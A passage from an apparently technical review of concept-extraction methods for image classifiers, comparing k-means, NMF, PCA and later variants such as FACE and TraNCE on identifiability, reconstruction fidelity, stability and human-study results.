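Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*, worked out what happens without it. Give every concept vector length 1. The best amount of vⱼ for an activation aᵢ is then the dot product aᵢ · vⱼ, and the squared error that remains is ‖aᵢ‖² − (aᵢ · vⱼ)². The lengths of the activations are fixed, so minimising the total error is the same as maximising

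Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖² cos² θᵢⱼ

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the activation and the concept vector of its group. This is a weighted version of spherical k-means, a method that clusters directions instead of locations. Long activations get more weight, and the cosine is squared, whereas ordinary spherical k-means adds up the cosines themselves. *Approximation Algorithms for Orthogonal Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2021) uses the same link in practice. Its algorithm starts by running weighted k-means on the directions of the data points, with their squared lengths as weights.

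For the five patches, orthogonal NMF has an error of about 5.5 at rank 2, compared with 10 for k-means and 0 for plain NMF. At rank 3, orthogonal NMF has zero error, while k-means still has an error of 4. Both methods use "eye and mouth together" as the third concept, so all of the remaining error arises because k-means can't represent weak and strong examples of the same thing.

Pompili and colleagues recommend orthogonal NMF over k-means and spherical k-means when an activation's length should not affect its group and longer activations should be more reliable. To illustrate this, they simulated 450 data points in six groups. Each point was its group's vector multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, plus noise whose size did not depend on that number. Orthogonal NMF recovered the groups more accurately than the other two methods. They built the simulation to meet both conditions,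 so it confirms the theory but does not show that network activations meet them.

The five patches confirm that Fel and colleagues were mistaken to put the orthogonality constraint on V, as VVᵀ = I. The dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfies this constraint, but NMF still uses both vectors for the mixed patch and has no error, while k-means has an error of 10. In the usual case, with fewer concepts than neurons, no dictionary can satisfy the constraint, because VVᵀ has one row per neuron but a rank of at most k, so it cannot be the identity matrix. The formula is correct in Pompili and colleagues, who use the letter V for the code. Fel and colleagues ran k-means itself, so the mistake does not affect their measurements.

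Ding and colleagues also argue that plain NMF, without the orthogonality, is close to fuzzy k-means, in which an activation can belong partly to several clusters. If each row of the code sums to 1, the NMF error of an activation a is

Σⱼ uⱼ² ‖a − vⱼ‖² + Σⱼ Σₗ uⱼuₗ (a − vⱼ) · (a − vₗ)

where the double sum runs over pairs of different concepts. The first part is the error of fuzzy k-means. Ding and colleagues expect the second part to be near zero, because positive and negative terms should cancel. For mixtures of two concepts this fails. The activation lies between the two concept vectors, so a − vⱼ and a − vₗ point in opposite directions and their product is negative. Scaled to sum to 1, the mixed patch is (0.5, 0.5). The first part is then 0.25 and the second is −0.25, which is how NMF reaches zero. Dropping the second part removes the very thing that lets NMF represent a mixture, so "soft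 clustering" is a poor description of NMF when concepts often appear together.

### When NMF has only one answer

NMF can fit the data exactly without finding the right concepts. Suppose the only patches available are (4, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), so that every patch contains both an eye and a mouth. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit them exactly. So do (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the codes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and so does any other pair of non-negative vectors with all three patches in the wedge between them, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3). One run might therefore return "eye" and "mouth", and another "mostly eye" and "mostly mouth", with the same error.

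The same problem may explain a result on real images. Lee and Seung had reported that NMF splits faces into parts such as noses and eyes, but when Ding and colleagues ran NMF with 16 vectors on a set of face photographs, many of the vectors looked like whole faces. They took this as a sign that NMF was clustering. Another possible reason is that nearly every face photograph contains a nose, a mouth and two eyes. Because the parts rarely appear separately, a dictionary of whole faces can fit about as well as a dictionary of parts.

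The original five patches do not have this problem. Two of them, (4, 0) and (0, 4), are pure examples, meaning activations in which only one concept is present, and they lie on the edges of the quadrant. Non-negative vectors cannot form a cone wider than the quadrant, and a narrower cone would leave these two patches out. The axes are therefore the only exact answer at rank 2, apart from the order and length of the vectors.

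Donoho and Stodden gave conditions of this kind in 2003. Gillis and others later developed a theory of "separable" NMF, which assumes that the data contain a pure example of every concept. Pure examples alone don't make plain NMF unique. In the set of three patches, (4, 2) and (2, 4) are pure examples of the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), but the axes fit the data equally well. It must also be impossible to widen the cone without making an entry negative, which is the case if every concept has a private neuron, one that is zero in all the other concept vectors.

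If both conditions hold, the answer is unique, and the proof is short. Suppose that A has rank k and that two non-negative dictionaries, V and W, each with k vectors, fit A exactly. Suppose also that V satisfies the conditions.

1. Each vector in V appears among the activations, up to its length, because there is a pure example of it. W must therefore reproduce it with non-negative coefficients, so V = WS for some matrix S with no negative entries.
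2. V has rank k, so S has an inverse and W = VS⁻¹. On a concept's private neuron, the entries of W are a row of S⁻¹ multiplied by a positive number. W has no negative entries, so S⁻¹ has none either.
3. A matrix and its inverse can both be non-negative only if every row and every column has a single positive entry. S can therefore only reorder the concept vectors and change their lengths.

A neuron only has to be private within one dictionary, so private neurons can exist even if networks represent concepts in superposition. For example, a neuron that responds to both snow and cars can be private to snow in a dictionary for St Bernards, provided no other concept in that dictionary involves it. The proof is most useful when private neurons exist but nobody knows which they are, because a user who knew could read the concepts from them directly, without NMF.

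Another way to remove the ambiguity is to choose the narrowest cone that fits. For the three mixed patches, that cone has the edges (2, 1) and (1, 2). This choice is right if the patches include pure examples, but not if "eye" and "mouth" are the real concepts. In *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) proposed a variant that also rules out the axes here, because it makes every concept vector a weighted average of data points, like a k-means centre.

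The availability of pure examples also depends on how a method divides the photographs. Small crops and segments are more likely than whole images to contain a single thing, while positions in a late feature map also reflect their surroundings. ACE's segments may therefore suit NMF better than one would expect from their usual pairing with k-means. However, the grey area around each segment could add a pattern to every activation.

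### When k-means finds the right groups

K-means can recover concepts whose activations form compact groups far from each other. Suppose all activations of a concept lie within a distance r of some point, these points are more than 4r apart, and k-means starts with one activation from each group as its centres. Every activation is then at most 2r from its own group's starting centre and more than 2r from every other, so the first assignment is correct. The new centres are the group averages, which also lie within r of their group's point, so the same bounds hold and the assignments never change.

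Random starts may not include one activation from each group, and keeping the best of several runs does not always help, because the wrong grouping can have the lowest error. Suppose a common concept has 500 activations at −1 and 500 at 1 on a line, and two rare concepts have one activation each, at 10 and 16. The groups satisfy the condition above with r = 1. The correct grouping has an error of 1,000, because every activation of the common concept is one unit from its centre. Splitting the common concept in two and merging the rare ones gives an error of 18. K-means therefore needs groups that are reasonably balanced in size as well as far apart.

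Activations are also unlikely to form compact groups if concepts vary in strength. Each concept's activations then spread out along a line from zero, and the lines for all concepts meet near zero. For example, a faint eye at (0.5, 0) is much closer to a faint mouth at (0, 0.5) than to a strong eye at (10, 0).

Concepts that occur together also make clustering harder, because their mixtures fill the space between the groups. NMF can handle these mixtures if the data also include pure examples of each concept. But if an eye and a mouth always appear in the same proportion, every activation is a multiple of one vector, such as (1, 1), and no method that uses only these activations can separate the two.

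### What the 2026 frameworks prove

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask when activations determine the concepts behind them. They assume that concepts occur with certain probabilities and that some process turns them into activations. A set of assumptions about the probabilities and the process is identifiable if any two explanations that satisfy it and predict the same activations have the same concepts, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them.

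They show with a small example that this can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, u and v, each half of the time. One possible explanation is that there are two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Another is that one concept occurs three quarters of the time, producing u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict the same data, but when the layer produces v, the concept that always produces v is certain to be present under the first explanation and has a 50% chance of being present under the second.

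Their main theorem reduces identifiability to comparing two sets of one-to-one transformations of the concept codes. The first set contains those that turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another, and the second contains those that turn one permitted way of mixing concepts into another. Under the theorem's assumptions, any two explanations that predict the same activations are related by a transformation in both sets, so the concepts are identifiable if only harmless transformations belong to both sets. The theorem assumes that different codes lead to different activations, or at least to different distributions of activations if there is noise, and that all permitted concept distributions cover the same full range of codes. It concerns the exact distribution of activations, so it gives no guarantee for a sample of 50 or 500 images.

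The theorem reproduces a known result for sparse dictionaries. Suppose each activation is an exact weighted sum of at most s concept vectors, and any 2s concept vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The dictionary is then identifiable up to order and scale. For example, if each activation uses at most two concepts, any four concept vectors must be independent, which is a mild requirement in a layer with 2,048 neurons.

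The conditions on the codes are much stronger. Every combination of s concepts must occur, with amounts that cover all positive and negative values. This version of the result does not apply to NMF, because NMF codes are never negative. Real concepts may also fail the combination requirement, since some pairs never appear in the same photograph. Sparse autoencoders come closest to this setting but usually do not force the concept vectors to be independent. Squires and Ravikumar note that these autoencoders therefore lack the same guarantee.

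Independent component analysis, an older factorization method, assumes that the amounts of the concepts are statistically independent, that at most one of them follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the mixing is linear and reversible. It does not require sparsity. An eye and a mouth would violate the independence assumption, because seeing one makes the other more likely.

The framework of Squires and Ravikumar also covers clusters in which each concept produces a Gaussian cloud of activations around its own mean. These clouds are identifiable even if they overlap, but k-means may not recover them. It draws a hard border through the overlap and assigns activations that fall across the border to the wrong cloud, which pushes the estimated centres further apart than the true means.

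Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, study how much the concepts retain about the network's output. They treat the encoder, which computes the codes, and the decoder, which rebuilds the activations, as separate functions, so their results hold for any pairing of the two. They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

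The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The fidelity error is the typical difference between the network's outputs on the two. The completeness error is the smallest error any function could achieve when predicting the original output from the codes. Rebuilding the activation and running the rest of the network is one such function, which gives the first inequality. The second inequality holds if the rest of the network never enlarges a difference between two activations by more than a factor of L. Many networks meet this condition, but L can be very large if many layers remain.

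Kůr and colleagues tested the bound on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. It always held but was loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at the last feature map. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the final layer's output, and at the feature map, errors at different positions partly cancelled. The ratio of fidelity error to the bound was nearly identical for NMF and for K-means with soft assignments in place of hard labels. The bound therefore favours one method over the other only if it reconstructs the activations better.

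At the last feature map, the contributions of ICE's concepts add up exactly to the reconstructed class score. The same holds whenever the decoder and the rest of the network are both linear apart from added constants. K-means centres would also meet this condition at the last feature map.

None of this guarantees that the concepts are the right ones, and Kůr and colleagues say that what the concepts mean needs a separate evaluation. In the example of the three mixed patches, if the class score is the eye channel minus the mouth channel, the patch (4, 2) scores 2. With the dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eye contributes 4 and the mouth −2. With (2, 1) and (1, 2), the "mostly eye" concept contributes 2 and the "mostly mouth" concept contributes nothing. Both dictionaries reconstruct the patch exactly and give contributions that add up to the correct score, but only the first shows that the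 mouth lowered the score.

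## Measurements of reconstruction, fidelity and stability

K-means loses information whenever concepts mix or vary in strength, but the size of the loss has to be measured on real networks. The usual test is to replace a network's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on k-means, PCA and NMF in the paper that introduced ICE. Later researchers also measured other properties, such as how much the concept vectors change from one sample of images to the next.

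### ICE's fidelity experiment

Zhang and colleagues used two ResNet50 classifiers, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one for the 200 bird species of CUB, a smaller collection. For each class and each method, they learned a dictionary from the last feature maps of the training images. They encoded images from outside the training set, rebuilt the feature maps from the codes and ran the remaining layers on the result. They repeated this with 5 to 50 concepts, in steps of five, which took about 1,000 hours of computing.

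They measured fidelity in two ways:

label agreement = (number of images that keep their predicted label) / (number of images)

relative score error = Σ |y − ŷ| / Σ |y|

The sums run over the images, y is the network's score for the true class, and ŷ is the score after reconstruction. The relative score error reflects every change in this score, while label agreement changes only if a different class scores highest. Zhang and colleagues made label agreement more lenient by considering only the top five classes.

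PCA came first on both measures, NMF was close behind, and k-means came last. All three improved with more concepts, but the gap between PCA and NMF grew. Zhang and colleagues point out that NMF can't use negative numbers and that PCA has an additional term, the average activation, which it subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. This in effect gives PCA one extra vector, which should matter most when there are few concepts, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap grew.

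K-means assigns only one concept to each position, but the resulting errors cancel over the training set because each centre is the average of its group. With only a linear step left before the output, k-means therefore reproduces the average St Bernard score of the training images exactly, though it loses much of the difference between individual St Bernard photographs.

With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the NMF or PCA reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user who needs exact explanations could accept this loss and use the reconstruction-based classifier instead of the original network. The explanation would then describe the model in use.

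The experiment tested the dictionaries on new images, so it gives some evidence about whether concepts can be reused, at least within a class. But it ran k-means on positions in the feature map as a substitute for ACE's image segments, and k-means might lose less information on segments.

### Five measurements on three networks

In 2023, Fel and colleagues applied the same three algorithms to the layer just before the output of ResNet50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training photographs per class, so these "images" were probably crops. The results for ResNet50 were:

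| Measurement | Better | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | lower | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity | higher | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability | lower | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distribution distance | lower | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Out-of-distribution score | lower | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

**Relative error** is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the activations. If size means length, the square of the relative error is the share of the squared activations that a method fails to reconstruct. This share was 29% for PCA, 32% for NMF and 44% for k-means. The order was the same in the other two networks, which is almost guaranteed mathematically. A k-means solution on non-negative activations also satisfies the constraints of NMF, so the best NMF solution can't have a larger error than the best k-means solution with the same number of concepts.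 PCA allows an even freer choice of vectors. Only the sizes of the gaps are therefore informative, and NMF's error is much closer to that of PCA than to that of k-means.

Fel and colleagues define **sparsity** as the proportion of non-zero coefficients, but their table must show the proportion of zeros. By the written definition, PCA would score 1 because it uses every concept for every activation, and k-means would score 1/k, which is close to 0. The table has them the other way round. The paper never states how many concepts were used for the table, but the k-means value of 0.95 implies k = 20, since the proportion of zeros for k-means is 1 − 1/k. Allowing for rounding, any k from 19 to 22 would fit, but 20 is also the default in the maintained CRAFT code.

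When k was 20, NMF used about 11 concepts for a typical ResNet50 activation. Fel and colleagues call NMF "moderately sparse", but a user would still have to read about 11 coefficients to understand one crop. NMF was sparser in the other networks, using about six concepts per activation in EfficientNetV2 and seven in MobileNetV2.

**Instability** measures how much the concept vectors change when the method is applied to different images. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from several subsets of 1,000 images, matched the vectors across subsets as closely as possible, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. Lower values are better in their table, so it presumably shows 1 minus the similarity. On that reading, matched vectors were about 23° apart for k-means, 31° for NMF and 52° for PCA. K-means was also the most stable in the other two networks, with an instability of 0.07 versus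 0.17 for NMF in EfficientNetV2, and 0.04 versus 0.16 in MobileNetV2.

The stability result is the best computed evidence for k-means, but the measure may favour it. Activations from one class share a large common part, which every k-means centre keeps because it is an average of activations. Suppose one sample gives the centre (10, 1, 0) and another gives (10, 0, 1). The two differ in everything except the common part, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 and their instability only 0.01. A dictionary of 20 copies of the class average would be almost perfectly stable. NMF can put the common part into a vector of its own, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. PCA vectors are also orthogonal, so a mismatched pair can easily have a similarity near zero. It would help to report how similar the different concepts within one dictionary are, or to subtract the class average from the centres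 before comparing them.

PCA does not depend on a random start, so its poor result needs another explanation. If the activations vary almost equally along two directions, a slightly different sample can rotate both components. The sign of a PCA vector is also arbitrary, so two runs may return v and −v, which describe the same axis but have a similarity of −1. Fel and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

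**Distribution distance** compares the original activations and the reconstructions as two clouds of points. Fel and colleagues call it FID, after a measure for image generators, but they compute the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. If a method reconstructed activation x as y and activation y as x, the distance would be zero although both reconstructions are wrong.

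The researchers expected k-means to do badly on this measure, where lower scores are better, because it collapses all activations onto a few points. It did do worst in MobileNetV2, scoring 0.33 while PCA and NMF both scored 0.24. But it tied with NMF in ResNet50, and in EfficientNetV2 it scored 0.46, slightly better than PCA at 0.47 but worse than NMF at 0.38.

**The out-of-distribution score** measures how far each reconstruction is from the closest original activation, to check whether it looks like something the network could have produced. K-means beat NMF only in EfficientNetV2, with 1.76 against 1.98. The two tied in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, and PCA came last in all three networks. Fel and colleagues had expected k-means to score best because it reconstructs every activation as a cluster centre, but a centre is an average and can lie some distance from any real activation.

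Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes a balance between the other two methods, and they use it in the rest of their paper. Whether a reader agrees depends on how they weigh the measurements. In the 15 comparisons between k-means and NMF (five measurements on three networks), k-means wins seven, NMF wins five, and three are ties. Three of the k-means wins are for sparsity, which follows directly from its constraint, and Fel and colleagues regard such extreme sparsity as a weakness. Without sparsity, NMF leads five to four. A user who mainly wants to find the same concepts each time could still reasonably choose k-means given these results.

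None of the five measurements shows whether the concepts are distinct from one another. Fel and colleagues also do not measure fidelity to the network's output, although Zhang and colleagues did.

### How a small error can change the prediction

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a photograph of a train produces the activation (10, 1). The network computes its "train" score with the weights (0.1, 3) and its "bus" score with the weights (0.3, 0). The photograph scores 4 for train and 3 for bus, so the network classifies it as "train".

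| Activation | Squared error | Train score | Bus score | Probability of train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original (10, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| reconstruction (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| reconstruction (8, 1) | 4 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 80% |

The reconstruction with the smaller error gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the weak neuron on which the train score depends, while the one with four times the error keeps the right answer. K-means, PCA and NMF minimise squared error without using the weights, so (10, 0) would score better under all three.

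In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found that reconstructing activations can change a real network's predictions. They started with images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, so any mistake had to come from the reconstruction. For the class "train", only 40% of the images kept their label after CRAFT's reconstruction. In other classes, such as "English springer" (a dog breed), the label stayed the same but the class probabilities shifted a lot.

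They go too far in arguing that a low reconstruction error offers no control over the predictions because later weights can enlarge any error. For a given network, the bound proved by Kůr and colleagues limits how far a reconstruction error can change the output, though it is too loose to rule out the wrong answer in the example above.

### FACE: adding the prediction to the objective

FACE is a version of NMF that penalises changes in the prediction. In the notation used so far, it minimises

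½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q), with no negative entry in U or V

Here p stands for the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations and q for those it computes from the reconstruction. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum runs over the classes, and the divergence is zero only if p and q are equal. In the train example, the divergence is about 1.01 for the reconstruction (10, 0) and 0.015 for (8, 1), so with a large enough λ, (8, 1) would have the lower FACE objective.

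Bhusal and colleagues justify this choice with Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q))

A small divergence guarantees a small change in the probabilities, but how much a small reconstruction error can change them depends on the network's weights. Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates don't work with the extra divergence term. Instead, FACE keeps the network fixed and changes U and V in small steps that reduce the objective, setting any negative entry to zero after each step.

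Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, using 25 concepts. They took ten classes from ImageNet, five from COCO (everyday scenes) and four from CelebA (celebrity portraits). FACE had the lowest divergence in all six combinations of network and dataset. Its margin was narrow on ImageNet with ResNet-34 (0.220, against 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE) and wide on CelebA (0.021, against 0.110 and 0.212). ICE had the lowest reconstruction error in every case but never the lowest divergence. This fits the argument, although ICE normally factorizes single positions and CRAFT factorizes averaged crops, so their errors may not be fully comparable.

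Three further scores depend on the importance of the concepts:

- **Insertion** starts from an empty code and adds the concepts in order of importance. The score is the average accuracy along the way.
- **Deletion** starts from the full code and removes the concepts in order of importance. The score is the average loss of accuracy.
- **Concentration** is the Gini index of the importance scores. It is 0 if all concepts matter equally and approaches 1 if a single concept has all the importance.

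Higher is supposed to be better for all three. Bhusal and colleagues call the last one sparsity, but it describes the importance scores and not the codes. K-means was absent from their main comparison. An appendix adds ACE, which uses k-means, for ResNet-34:

| | ACE | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 0.691 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet, deletion | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
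| ImageNet, concentration | 0.429 | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |
| COCO, insertion | 0.502 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO, deletion | 0.577 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, concentration | 0.482 | 0.623 | 0.874 | 0.947 |

ACE did worst overall, although it beat ICE on deletion for ImageNet. The table is a weak test of k-means against NMF, because ACE also uses different pieces of the images. Bhusal and colleagues did not compute ACE's reconstruction error, which they consider specific to factorization, but k-means has one too, and Fel and colleagues had already measured it. Bhusal and colleagues also seem to have evaluated every method on the images from which it extracted its concepts, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods perform on new data.

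### High scores from a single concept

FACE's scores are close to the highest possible values. With 25 concepts, the concentration can't exceed 24/25, or 0.96, which happens when one concept has all the importance. FACE scored 0.947 on COCO with ResNet-34 and 0.949 with MobileNetV2. The other two scores have similar maximums: insertion comes to 0.98 if adding the first concept is enough to classify every image correctly, and deletion comes to 25/26, or about 0.96, if removing the first concept is enough to misclassify every image.

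A dictionary could therefore get the top score with one vector for "train" as a whole and 24 vectors that hardly matter. That would be little help to someone who wants to know whether the network relies on the rails, the windows or the shape of the engine. Insertion and deletion reward a dictionary for concentrating the evidence for a class in few concepts, which may work against keeping those concepts distinct. FACE's concepts can be more specific than "train" as a whole. In one example, its top concept for "rabbit" was the fur on the body, while CRAFT's was the head. But Bhusal and colleagues ran no study with human participants and acknowledge that the extra term's effect on interpretability is unknown.

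They also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. Insertion and deletion rose steeply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off, and concentration rose as well. They recommend 25 for this reason, as earlier work had used. Some of the rise is probably arithmetic, because the ceilings depend on the number of concepts too:

| Concepts | Highest insertion | Highest deletion | Highest concentration |
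|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The ceilings rise quickly up to 25 and barely change afterwards, much like the reported curves. A method whose first concept always determined the prediction would produce this pattern even if the additional concepts contributed nothing.

### Where FACE's advantage comes from

CRAFT uses plain NMF, which minimises only the reconstruction error. FACE adds a second goal, which should never lower that error. But FACE had a lower error than CRAFT in four of the six comparisons. On CelebA with MobileNetV2, for example, the error was 0.156 for FACE and 0.247 for CRAFT. If both methods factorized the same activations, CRAFT's NMF must have stopped well short of the best solution, and at least some of FACE's advantage would come from better optimisation.

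The appendices support this suspicion. For ImageNet and COCO, Bhusal and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-34, the average divergence was 0.302 both at this value and at 10⁻²⁵, where the extra term has practically no weight. The divergence rose at larger values, to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. Penalising the divergence more heavily should not increase it if the algorithm finds the best solution, so the algorithm evidently did not find it. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching the probabilities of 1,000 classes at once is hard.

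The evidence isn't consistent, however. They also report that a small λ clearly improved insertion and deletion on ImageNet, and that replacing the divergence with the squared difference of the class scores lowered insertion from 0.969 to 0.911. Both results suggest that the term has some effect. The 0.302 also doesn't match the 0.220 in their main results for the same network and number of concepts. For CelebA they used λ = 10⁵, and the extra term may well be the reason for the low divergence there.

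The starting point made a large difference. FACE starts from a method called NNDSVD, which takes the best factorization without sign restrictions and derives non-negative starting values from it. Bhusal and colleagues compared this with a random start for one class, "golf":

| | Random start | NNDSVD start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Divergence | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Stability across subsets | 0.64 | 0.84 |
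| Insertion | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Deletion | 0.39 | 0.92 |

This result covers only one class, but the gap in deletion is wider than any gap between FACE and CRAFT in the main results. If both papers measured stability as cosine similarity, the NNDSVD start gives a value close to the 0.86 that Fel and colleagues found earlier for NMF on ResNet50, while the random start gives about the same stability as their PCA. The stability of NMF relative to k-means may therefore depend heavily on how NMF is initialized. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined stability in other settings.

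The results for FACE at least show that fidelity needs its own measurement. Its average divergence was 0.302 and the total change in the probabilities was 0.532, which means the reconstruction moved about 27% of the probability to other classes in a typical image. Yet FACE kept the top label in every class that Bhusal and colleagues tested.

### Non-linear reconstruction in TraNCE

Every method so far rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) consider this too simple for classes that look very similar, such as dog breeds. In *TraNCE*, they replace NMF with a variational autoencoder, a pair of small neural networks. The encoder compresses each activation into a few numbers with some random variation, and the decoder turns these numbers back into an activation.

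Because the decoder is non-linear, a concept no longer has one fixed direction in activation space. Raising its coefficient can change the activation in different ways depending on the other coefficients. The concepts' contributions also no longer add up exactly to the reconstructed class score, whereas with ICE they do at the last feature map. This is a drawback for a reusable dictionary, and one would expect a clear gain in fidelity to justify it.

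Akpudo and colleagues measured the gain on ResNet50 and InceptionV3 with 32 concepts and four classes: Australian kelpie, chihuahua, macaw and eagle. They used the relative score error of Zhang and colleagues, apparently subtracted from 100% so that higher is better. They introduced a second measure, coherence, and averaged the two into a "Faith" score.

Coherence comes from signal processing. It treats the network's outputs and the outputs after reconstruction as two signals, splits each into frequencies and measures how strongly the signals are related at each frequency s:

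coherence(s) = |G₁₂(s)|² / (G₁₁(s) G₂₂(s))

G₁₁ and G₂₂ describe the strength of each signal at that frequency, and G₁₂ describes what they share. The result lies between 0 and 1. Akpudo and colleagues interpret it as the consistency of the concepts, but it does not depend on scale. If a reconstruction halved every score, the coherence would still be 1, although the relative score error would be 50%. Outputs for a set of images also have no natural order in time, so it is unclear what their frequencies mean. The coherence was at least 98% for every concept-based method, so it does little to distinguish them.

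TraNCE had the highest Faith score in five of the eight combinations of network and class, but it never led the best linear method by more than 0.3 percentage points. On ResNet50, CRAFT scored higher than TraNCE for the macaw, and PCA did for the eagle. TraNCE's autoencoder has about 5.3 million weights at ResNet50's last feature map, around 80 times as many numbers as an NMF dictionary of 32 concepts. Such small gains from a more flexible model suggest that weighted sums already capture nearly everything the last layer uses, although Akpudo and colleagues claim to prove that a valid decomposition should be non-linear.

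Their results are more useful as a check on the older experiments. In all eight combinations, PCA had higher fidelity than ICE's NMF, which had higher fidelity than ACE, the same order that Zhang and colleagues found. For the chihuahua class on InceptionV3, for example, PCA scored 96.3%, NMF 93.6% and ACE 86.3%. The ResNet50 results for ACE are doubtful because, unlike the InceptionV3 results, they are identical to those of SHAP, a method that scores pixels, for three of the four classes. This looks like a copying error.

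CRAFT had higher fidelity than ICE's NMF in all eight combinations, by 0.7 to 4.8 points. Both use NMF, so the choice between factorizing crops and positions may matter about as much as the choice between NMF and PCA.

Akpudo and colleagues also tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 concepts and found that the Faith score rose only marginally as the number of concepts increased. Judging by the spread of the concepts' weights, they found that only 15 to 24 of the 32 concepts contrasted clearly with the rest, depending on the network and class. They describe the others as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, and report that these had no effect on the Faith score. A dictionary can thus reproduce the network's output almost perfectly even when a quarter to a half of its concepts are not clearly distinct from the others.

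## Studies with human participants

A dictionary full of near-duplicate concepts can still reproduce a network's output, so fidelity scores don't measure whether people can tell the concepts apart. Several research groups have asked people to match, name or use the concepts. Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the algorithms, testing k-means, PCA and NMF on the same feature maps. The studies of ACE and CRAFT either tested no rival method or compared whole procedures rather than the algorithms alone.

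### ICE's matching task

Zhang and colleagues recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 157 of whom completed the survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of the three methods and three scenarios: ResNet50 on ImageNet, Inception-V3 on ImageNet, and ResNet50 on the CUB bird photographs.

In each question, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five examples. They had to pick the candidate that matched the highlighted area, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Every dictionary had ten concepts, and the candidates were the five with the highest weights. Participants answered five practice questions and 15 scored ones.

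The task tests both separability and reuse, since participants can only do well if the five candidates look different from one another and the target concept looks the same in a new image as in its examples. The images came from outside the training set, but only from the 10% that activated the target concept most strongly, so the test covers only clear cases of each concept.

| Scenario | NMF | k-means | PCA | p, NMF vs k-means | p, NMF vs PCA | p, k-means vs PCA |
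|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 | <0.001 | 0.754 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The p values are corrected for three comparisons per scenario. PCA clearly did worst. Its concepts preserve the network's output well, but people struggle to recognise them. NMF scored higher than k-means every time, but the difference was significant only for Inception-V3.

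In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim "superior performance in interpretability and fidelity" for NMF, but in their results section they say only that the NMF concepts are "at least equally interpretable" to those from clustering. Later papers have tended to repeat the stronger claim. For example, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) says the study showed that NMF concepts are more interpretable than k-means concepts, without mentioning that two of the three comparisons were not significant.

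Participants also described each candidate in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar these descriptions were across people by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. NMF and k-means scored similarly in every scenario (0.59 against 0.56, 0.57 against 0.53, and 0.70 for both on birds). The only significant differences on this measure were in the bird scenario, where both methods scored higher than PCA.

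People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first scenario, the PCA group got 38% of the questions right and the NMF group got 74%, but both groups reported an average confidence of about 78%. Satisfaction ratings did not favour NMF either. On birds, k-means was rated 4.1, NMF 3.7 and PCA 3.0, and only the gap between k-means and PCA was significant. Researchers who relied on such ratings alone could easily have missed how badly PCA did.

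### What 17 people per group can show

Zhang and colleagues had 157 participants in nine groups, or about 17 per group, and fewer if the total includes the people they excluded for scoring below 20%. A non-significant result from groups this small is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

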